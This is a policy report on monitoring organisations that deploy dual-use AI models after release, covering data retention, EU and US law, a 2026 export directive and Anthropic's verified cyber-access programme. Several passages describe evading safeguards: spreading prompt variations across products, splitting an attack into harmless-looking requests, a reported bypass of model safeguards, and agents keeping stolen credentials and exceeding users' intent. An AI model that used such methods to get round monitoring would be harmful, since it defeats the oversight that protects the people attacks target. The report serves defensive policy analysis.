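# Monitoring the Deployers of Dual-Use AI Models After Release: Annual Reports, Audit Rights and Public Compliance Data

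## Who deploys a released model, and what others know about them

A small number of companies train powerful AI models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks from written instructions. Many more organisations run those models, build products on them or resell them. The company that trains and releases a model is its developer. An organisation that uses someone else's model, or builds it into a product or service, is a deployer, and the person or firm that uses the deployer's product is the end user. Monitoring deployers after release means finding out what they do with the model and whether they meet the conditions attached to it.

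The need is greatest with dual-use models, whose abilities serve both legitimate work and serious harm. In computer security, a company looking for a hole in its own software so it can close it may send a model exactly the same request as an intruder looking for that hole to get in. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert review, notes that limits on harmful cyber use can also slow the people building defences. Citing the same review, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes how a model that writes laboratory protocols, troubleshoots experiments and designs proteins can speed up the search for new medicines but can also help someone make a weapon. If the wording of a request does not show whether its purpose is legitimate, the developer needs to know who is asking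 and why, and often does not.

### Forms of release

A developer can release a model to selected customers, through a paid interface, through a cloud company that resells it, or as a download. This choice strongly affects what the developer can observe afterwards.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses the first three of these for a single underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share that model, and Fable has extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Mythos goes to approved partners, with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable is on general sale, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how it routes riskier requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to weaker models. By November 2026 both had reached version 5.2, with the same split between them, according to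 Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

When a developer selects its customers, it knows who they are before they use the model, and there are few enough of them to question individually. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders had about 50 partners in April 2026, with about 150 more organisations joining in June.

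A developer that offers a model through a paid interface has each customer's account, payment details, prompts and answers, though it doesn't necessarily read the prompts and answers. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps them for 30 days and scans them automatically, but by default none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after the automated systems have flagged it.

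Resale through a cloud company is the hardest form to describe, because who receives the customers' data varies by contract and sometimes changes from month to month. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to models, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since reversed the arrangement and now keeps the data, does any human review itself, and shares none of the data with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

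On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data, while Microsoft handles log-in and usage tracking. For OpenAI's models on the same platform, Microsoft runs the model and tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. Google sells Claude in "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed" versions, and the two companies' documents conflict about data sharing. Google Cloud tells customers of its Agent Platform that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic tells the same customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. One of these accounts is probably out of date, but neither customers nor regulators could tell which from the documents alone.

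Once someone downloads a model, its developer can see almost nothing of how it is used. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that someone who runs a downloaded model on rented servers still leaves data with a hosting company, while someone who uses private hardware does not. Outsiders can still see the modified copies that people choose to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 such copies for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, which shows how widely the models have spread but not how people use them.

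### One request, followed up the chain

Suppose a software company sells a tool that checks code for security flaws. The tool is built on Claude Fable 5.1, which the company buys through Bedrock. A programmer at a bank pastes in a few hundred lines and asks whether anyone could break in.

The programmer is the end user and knows the most. She knows whose code it is, whether the bank asked for the check, and what she will do with the answer, but she may well not know which model the tool uses.

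The software company, as the deployer, knows which client the request came from and usually which log-in. It adds instructions to the user's question, decides what else the model can access (the bank's code store, say, or a test server), and sees what the tool does with the answer. It has a contract with the bank and can ask whether the code belongs to it. It cannot see what happens once the answer leaves the tool, and it has a record to check later only if it chose to keep one. Google Cloud advises its Claude customers to switch on 30 days of logging so that they can trace misuse by their users, which implies that some do not.

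AWS receives a block of text under the software company's account. The text need not identify the bank or the programmer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what their end users enter, and AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically. Some customers are temporarily exempt from this storage. AWS staff may review anything the scan flags. If something looks wrong, AWS may email the address on the deployer's account to ask about the use, because AWS has the text but not its context, and it may suspend a customer that does not reply.

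Anthropic, at the far end of this route, made human review a condition of access, but it receives neither the programmer's question nor the answer. If the software company had bought the same model through Foundry, Anthropic would have processed both.

A deployer has more context about how its own product is used, while the cloud company or the developer sees requests from many deployers with less context about each. Anthropic explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If the attacker spreads those variations evenly over ten companies' products, each company sees only a tenth of them. Only a cloud company or developer that handles the requests from all ten can see the full pattern.

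### Who counts as a deployer

The software company is easy to classify as a deployer. Other cases are harder, and a reporting duty that misclassifies them will leave out some deployers or require reports from the wrong people.

A bank that buys direct access to a model for only its own staff to use is a deployer. It has no outside customers, but it writes the instructions, connects the tools and controls the records. If it bought the finished code checker instead, it would be an end user. A firm may not know about all the AI its staff use, and it cannot include unknown uses in an annual statement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held by the US standards institute NIST in 2025 complained of not knowing which AI systems their colleagues were using, including on personal devices.

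A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own examples) and sells the result is a deployer in relation to the original developer. It is also a developer in relation to its own customers, because it has changed the model and is best placed to say how. Others may learn very little about the change. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model that Microsoft runs, Microsoft tests the result for harmful responses and logs only whether it passed.

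Knowledge of how a model is used is split differently between platform and customer when the platform is for agents, meaning models that plan and act over many steps. Microsoft, for example, offers a platform where customers can build agents that use Claude for reasoning. The customer sets the goal, but the platform may hold the fullest record of what the agent then did, and the harm from an agent can come more from its actions than from any text. Both are deployers in the ordinary sense, the platform because it has built the model into a service and the customer because it uses the model. A full account would therefore need information from both.

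A reseller that only passes requests through chooses neither the purpose nor the tools, and calling it a deployer would make the word cover every company on the route. A better name is host, for a company that runs the model for others, or intermediary, for one that only relays requests. Both matter here because they hold evidence and can also hide it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of such services, notes that a customer behind a reseller cannot verify which model is answering without extra mechanisms. The host may likewise know little about the customer, because it may see only the intermediary's account. Some intermediaries pass on a little more. LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider* lists no prompt logging and zero days of retention for its route to Claude, along with a "safety identifier" that is forwarded with the request.

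Legal and technical texts define these roles differently. The EU's AI Act separates the deployer from the "downstream provider", the firm that builds an application on someone else's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a hiring example in which the model's developer passes documentation to a downstream provider, which supplies software and instructions to a human resources department. The department is the deployer and answers to the job applicants. Under these definitions, the software company in the code checker example is a downstream provider, and the bank, so far called the end user, is the deployer. Each role carries different duties.

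American texts often use "deploy" to mean a developer's release of its own model. Rao and colleagues call tests before release "pre-deployment" evaluations, but in the same document they list "downstream deployers" separately from model developers. Anthropic writes of "responsibly deploying" its own models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register a model before "public deployment", meaning its release. Because of this ambiguity, a rule about monitoring "after deployment" could bind the software company in the example, or only Anthropic.

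### What there is to know after release

Stein and colleagues sort the information that arises once a model is in use into three kinds. This scheme first appeared in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay by Stein and Dunlop (2024).

| Kind of information | Examples | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Which applications contain the model; volume of requests by sector and region | The host |
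| Application use | The purpose of a request; the tools an application gives the model; conversation logs, with consent | The firm that built the application |
| Impacts and incidents | Harms and near-misses; counts of refused requests and closed accounts | Often nobody in full; outside observation usually serves better |

The information that only a deployer holds is mostly in the middle row, but less of that row is exclusive to deployers than the table suggests, because the host processes the text of the same requests. Only the deployer can link that text to the end user's identity, the purpose the end user gave, and what the application went on to do. Part of the purpose may reach the host in advance, since Google Cloud makes some customers answer questions about their company and use case before it enables Fable 5, but those answers state only what the customer intends to do. Deployers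 may also be the first to hear when something goes wrong in their own product.

Stein and colleagues designed the scheme with society-wide effects in mind, such as biased hiring or an industry's dependence on a single model, and many of their suggested measures are totals. A total can show that banks send twice as many requests as last year, but not that one customer was mapping a hospital's network in order to attack it. Information about individual customers therefore matters most for dual-use models, but it is also the most private and the most difficult to collect. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that requiring firms to report how much misuse they find gives them a reason to find less.

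Firms currently share little of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that none gave detailed statistics on the use of its main model. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, stated that they lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. Rao and colleagues cite contractual privacy promises to business customers, and personal data in the logs, among the reasons firms cannot share what they have. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt collected more than 70 examples of organisations gathering or documenting such information, but still counted barriers to data sharing and misaligned incentives among the main obstacles.

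There are three main ways to learn more about how deployers use a model. In a report, a deployer periodically tells a developer or regulator how it used the model and whether it kept to the conditions. In an audit, someone else examines the deployer's records, systems or premises. Publication makes the results public, for named deployers or for groups of them. Each costs money and exposes somebody's secrets, so it is worthwhile only if it adds enough to the logs, account details and customer questionnaires that developers and hosts already have.

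## What the law now requires of deployers

As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires an ordinary deployer of a dual-use model to report on how it uses the model. The EU has adopted duties that would produce useful records, but they cover only certain uses and don't begin until December 2027. US laws on powerful models apply to developers. In June 2026, the US government briefly used export law to control who could use two models. China requires some deployers to register their products.

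### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. A system counts as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.

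In the code checker example, the bank is the deployer under the Act, and the software company is a provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text of the obligations on deployers of high-risk systems.

| Duty | What the deployer must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch how the system operates, following the provider's instructions | The provider, where relevant |
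| Warning of risk | Stop using the system if use as instructed may endanger health, safety or basic rights | The provider or distributor, and the authority |
| Serious incidents | Report immediately | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
| Logs | Keep automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
| Registration | For public bodies only: register, and refuse to use a system missing from the EU database | The EU database |
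| Cooperation | Work with authorities on any action they take over the system | The authority |

The log duty is probably the most useful of these for an auditor. Its six-month period is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps traffic to its most capable models. When a system runs on its provider's servers, the deployer may not control the logs, in which case the provider must keep them for the same period. Banks and other financial firms store the logs with the records that financial law already requires, and they meet the basic monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

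The two reporting duties are better suited to faulty products than to hostile users. A deployer must warn the authority when using the system "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. Someone who uses a system to plan an attack is not following the instructions, so a deployer could reasonably conclude that this duty doesn't apply. The incident duty begins only after serious harm, such as a death or a failure of critical infrastructure. Neither duty requires regular reports on normal use. The law requires an annual report only for one form of biometric identification.

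National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand documents, inspect without notice and enter business premises, and the AI Act extends these powers to deployers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the same general powers over the systems it supervises. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out how the Office may use them. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal premises. The Office can also order a company to explain its system or preserve its data, and can appoint independent auditors to help. It may begin with a "simple request" for information, which a company can ignore but can be fined for answering falsely. If the Office demands the information by formal decision, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company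 complies.

But the AI Office supervises very few deployers. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. It supervises the deployers of those systems only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If the bank used a coding product that Anthropic had built on its own model, the AI Office could inspect Anthropic, but only a national authority could inspect the bank.

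A national authority and the AI Office would have to work together to compare the deployer's records with the developer's. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A developer that deletes prompts after 30 days would no longer have them by then, unless the Office had already ordered it to keep them.

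Deployers' duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A system lawfully on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, even if its provider sells more copies afterwards. Developers now replace their models every few months, so how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. The amended text does not clearly settle this.

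### Why dual-use work can fall outside the EU list

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on the worst thing the underlying model can do. A bank that uses a model to rank job applicants is deploying a high-risk system, because employment is on the list of high-risk uses, and from December 2027 it must monitor the system and keep logs. If the bank uses the same model to find holes in banking software and write code that exploits them, it probably has neither duty, because vulnerability research is not on the list. The design of proteins or viruses is not on the list either.

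Annex III's critical infrastructure category is narrow. It covers AI that acts as a safety component in running things such as water, electricity and road traffic. According to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count, so a water company's scanner for security flaws would normally fall outside the category. An agent with permission to change settings in a running treatment plant might fall inside it, because under the July amendments a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

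The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed. Adding cyber or biological research as an area would require new legislation.

A deployer can also become a provider, with much heavier duties, if it gives a high-risk purpose to a general system that wasn't high-risk. Under the July amendments, the original provider must then hand over documentation and describe known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid this obligation.

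Two sets of rules apply outside the high-risk list. Every deployer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but need not report on them. The Act also bans certain uses of any AI system. The July amendments added bans on using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. For deployers, these bans depend on purpose, so using even a lawful, general system to make such material is illegal, but using a badly protected system for something else is not. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for attack software or biological weapons, but it would overlap with criminal law and would not by itself give an authority regular information about who was breaking it.

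The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which require the developer to assess and reduce serious risks from its model. This gives the developer a reason to monitor its customers, but the customers have no obligations to the authorities under these rules.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. Illinois was the most recent, and its bill passed shortly before a June 2026 federal proposal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three laws put their duties on developers.

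California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is far more than an ordinary business could afford. A company that buys access to such a model, adds its own instructions and sells the result has not trained it, so it has no duties under the law, however dangerous its product might be.

The developer must publish safety documents and report the most serious incidents to the state. An incident report might name a deployer if the deployer's product was involved. But the law defines incidents as events such as stolen model weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm. A developer that closes a customer's account for scanning hospital networks would not normally have to report it.

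### The June 2026 export directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government began using mandatory measures.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, on Mondaq, Anthropic would need a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Press reports cited in the analysis said another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way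 around the models' safeguards. Anyone using this method could access the models' full cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone the same day.

Part of the difficulty was probably that a developer can tell from an account which company is its customer, but usually not the nationality of the person typing. For example, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, was an American customer, but part of its software team worked in Canada.

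Legion sued the government on 23 June. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports the company's claim that the order was unlawful and caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asks what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

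On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone for Fable 5, the version on general sale, so it did not help Legion. On the same day another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government.

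The government lifted the directive on 30 June. For the four days before that, only organisations on a list approved by officials could use Mythos 5. This list was closer to a federal register of deployers than anything in American AI legislation. It identified the organisations, the necessary first step in monitoring, but the terms Mayer Brown describes did not require them to report how they used the model.

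### Whether remote access is an export

The directive rested on the disputed idea that export law covers letting a foreigner ask questions of a program. Export law clearly covers sending a controlled machine or file abroad, but its application to paid access to Claude is much less clear, because the customer sends and receives text while the model stays on a server.

The government interprets giving someone remote access to a model as a "release" of controlled technology, which needs a licence if the government requires one. Commerce relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown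 accepts that concern about this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities.

One argument for the opposing reading is Commerce's own past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still has them on its website. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

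The letter had other problems. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, not models as such. The military intelligence power is tied to particular countries, but the directive applied to every foreign person, including Canadians.

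The opposing reading looks stronger on the evidence Mayer Brown presents, mainly because the government would have to explain away three of its own opinions. The pending bill is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims. No court has decided the question. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion withdrew its case after the directive ended.

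Whether remote access is an export matters for monitoring because an export licence can carry conditions, and the government can check whether the buyer keeps to them. If it is, Commerce could attach such conditions to a deployer's use of a model without a new AI law. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading would also cover many cloud services with foreign users, especially security tools that find software flaws. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with the attack abilities of these particular models.

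### The FRONTIER Act

Three weeks after the directive ended, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on federal oversight of frontier models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties.

The bill's audits and reports would all fall on developers. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "deploy" means to release a model, so its rules about deployment bind Anthropic and not Anthropic's customers. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

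- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months.

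The licensed assessors could still learn something about deployers. They would examine the developer's "risk-monitoring", including for risks that arise when third parties use its models, and could reasonably ask how the developer checks its customers and what it does when it finds misuse. But their right of access covers only the developer's records, staff and systems. If the developer has never asked a customer for its logs, or has agreed not to keep the customer's prompts, the assessors cannot get those logs or prompts from the customer.

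The bill could affect deployers directly in an emergency, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could limit the order to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and so cut off one group of users without affecting the others, which Anthropic said it could not do at short notice in June.

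An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer in the restricted activity, which would probably include a cloud company that kept selling access. The civil penalty is up to $10 million for each day of violation, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison. By default, the order would cover modified versions of the model, so fine-tuning would not get around it. Such orders would stop dangerous use once somebody had found it, but the bill gives the Secretary no regular source of information about deployers that would help find it.

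According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), such orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June letter, but it might not prevent another one. The letter was based on a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Commerce could argue that export controls on that ground were unaffected.

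The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it expressly allows them to regulate deployers and users. It also excludes a company that is "solely a deployer" from its definition of a developer. California could therefore require annual reports from companies that use dual-use models. It would have more trouble requiring Anthropic to collect those reports, because that might count as a new duty on a developer.

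The bill has not become law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety bills in both parties, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with different parties controlling Congress and the White House.

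A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies only if the computing used to train the system cost more than $100 million and an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A very large cloud reseller might conceivably meet that test, but the software company with the code checker would not.

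### China's register of applications

China, unlike the EU and the United States, has a public register of products built on other companies' models. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company behind it must deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before launch.

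A company that offers its own model must go through a security assessment and file the model with the regulator. A company whose application calls a model that someone else has already filed can take a shorter route and register with the regulator's local office, which gives the application a number. The company must then display the underlying model's name and filing number in the product or on its information page. Users can therefore find out which model they are using, whereas the programmer at the bank in the earlier example may well not know.

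The regulator publishes lists of filed services and registered applications. By the end of 2024 it had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 105 applications during that year. These were probably not all the Chinese products built on filed models at the time. Some had probably not registered, and many didn't need to, because the rules don't cover tools that a company uses only internally or services with no influence on public opinion. A code checker sold to banks could be exempt on both grounds.

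Each published entry identifies an application and the company responsible for it. An inspector could use the entries to find companies to inspect, and a developer could compare them with its own customer accounts to find resellers it didn't know about. The entries don't show how many people use a product, what they ask it or how often the company has blocked someone. If a registered writing assistant became popular with people producing malicious code, its public entry would not change.

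## What developers now require of verified customers

A security company that wants an AI model's help with attack techniques faces more conditions under Anthropic's terms than under any AI law now in force in the United States or the EU. Claude normally blocks much of this work, such as proving that an intruder could exploit a particular flaw. Customers with a legitimate need can ask Anthropic to lift some of the blocks (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

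The programme at first covered less capable models and had a single level of access. By October 2026 Anthropic had divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, previously available only to selected partners. Some of these partners took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. FIS, whose systems move money for financial institutions, says in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it used Glasswing to test Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems.

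| Tier | Work it allows | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks on computer systems; writing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

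Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so officials can learn which organisations want the fewest restrictions. This arrangement resembles the list of trusted partners under the June export directive, except that organisations apply voluntarily.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also forbids any request in which the user states a malicious intent, though few attackers are likely to do so. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, and the blocks on dangerous biology stay in place.

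### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

For Defense Access, an applicant proves its identity, describes its security work and attests to a few security controls. The Red Team tier also requires evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent document such as a client reference or a redacted test report.

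| Requirement | How Anthropic establishes it |
|---|---|
| Identity | Checked: photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus registration details for an organisation |
| Control of a linked cloud account | Checked: the applicant runs a command from the account |
| Accreditations and memberships | Checkable in public registers |
| Past security work | Partly checkable: some applicants supply redacted reports |
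| Number of users, and limits on API keys (the codes that let software call the model) | Enforced by software in Anthropic's own Console |
| Background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | Attested (the two higher tiers) |
| Advance permission for each test | Attested by in-house and government teams |

If a Red Team customer exceeds its cap, every workspace in its organisation automatically loses the special access until the customer is back within the cap. Anthropic describes these automatic limits only for customers who use its own Console. Customers who get access through a cloud company may depend more on their own controls.

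Permission is the most important item for preventing misuse, because a test attack and a real break-in can involve the same steps, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed. In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test beforehand, but Anthropic does not list the approvals themselves among the documents it requests. Its list of evidence for testing firms, which attack other companies' systems for a living, doesn't include even that confirmation, although the tier covers only authorised tests.

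After approval, an administrator can also add colleagues up to the cap without a new application. In the two higher tiers, these colleagues must belong to the team named in the application and meet the same security requirements, but Anthropic relies on the customer to apply these rules.

### Separate approval for serving clients

Approval initially covers only independent research into flaws and work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure. To use its access for clients, a company needs separate approval for each service or product, and a company officer must sign off on it.

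Anthropic accepts two kinds of application. In a managed service, the applicant's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model. The code checker from the earlier example would probably not qualify, because the programmer at the bank types her own question. Its maker could still sell it with the ordinary safeguards.

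Anthropic learns from these applications what a product does and who operates it, but the listed requirements do not include clients' names. In its general advice on safeguards, Anthropic lets companies choose whether to send it an identifier for each end user. It asks them to scramble any identifier first, so that it can recognise a repeat offender without learning who the person is.

Customers who serve clients without approval breach the terms and can be removed. Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. But it has to see the activity first, and the programme's guide doesn't mention periodic reports from customers or visits to their premises. Companies that serve clients must accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, and those that use Google's Agent Platform must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum. The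 guide doesn't give the terms of either addendum, so either could contain a reporting duty or an audit right.

Anthropic's main continuing source of information is therefore customers' traffic, and by default Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention. But an organisation that already has an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work on every model in the programme. Such a customer could have looser safeguards and leave no stored text to search later.

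In October Anthropic told applicants that Amazon Bedrock did not yet support the human review of flagged traffic that the programme normally requires, so it admitted only Bedrock customers who had an exemption from retention. AWS, however, says its own staff may review flagged Fable traffic.

OpenAI verifies customers for security work through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Under the data terms it publishes for business customers in general, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default, and a customer needs its approval for zero retention. An approved customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its automated systems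 flag and have staff read it. This lets OpenAI examine a suspicious customer's later requests, but it can't recover text it has already discarded, and the notice may lead the customer to behave more carefully.

### Why checking one exchange at a time misses some misuse

Under ordinary zero data retention, an automated filter can still examine a request and its answer before the provider discards them. This works when a single exchange is clearly dangerous, but fails when someone divides an attack into pieces that each look harmless.

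Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many defenders ask each of these questions, so a filter that blocked them all would be useless for security work. The warning sign is that the same person asked both about the same target, and a system that has deleted the first conversation can't connect it to the second.

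Stolen log-ins present a similar problem. A thief using a bank's account may send requests that would be normal from another customer, so only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic would show the change. AI agents can spread an attack further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

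A provider could keep only a score or a short description of each exchange instead of the full text, but it would have to decide in advance which details to keep, and it might leave out one that later turns out to matter. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

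Anthropic introduced compulsory 30-day retention in June 2026 for this reason. It expected customers to dislike the policy and admitted in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't, and in August it previewed a system that would let its customers keep zero retention. Anthropic announced a similar system in September.

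### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still keeps the text, but in storage that the customer controls. It works in five steps.

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account. It holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log.
2. The service writes encrypted records to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. They stay there for 30 days.
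3. Automated software scans the records for patterns. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. The scans look for signs of offensive cyber or biological work, stolen credentials, and agents that exceed what their users intended.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged conversations, but none of their text, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains.
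5. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't open the conversations.

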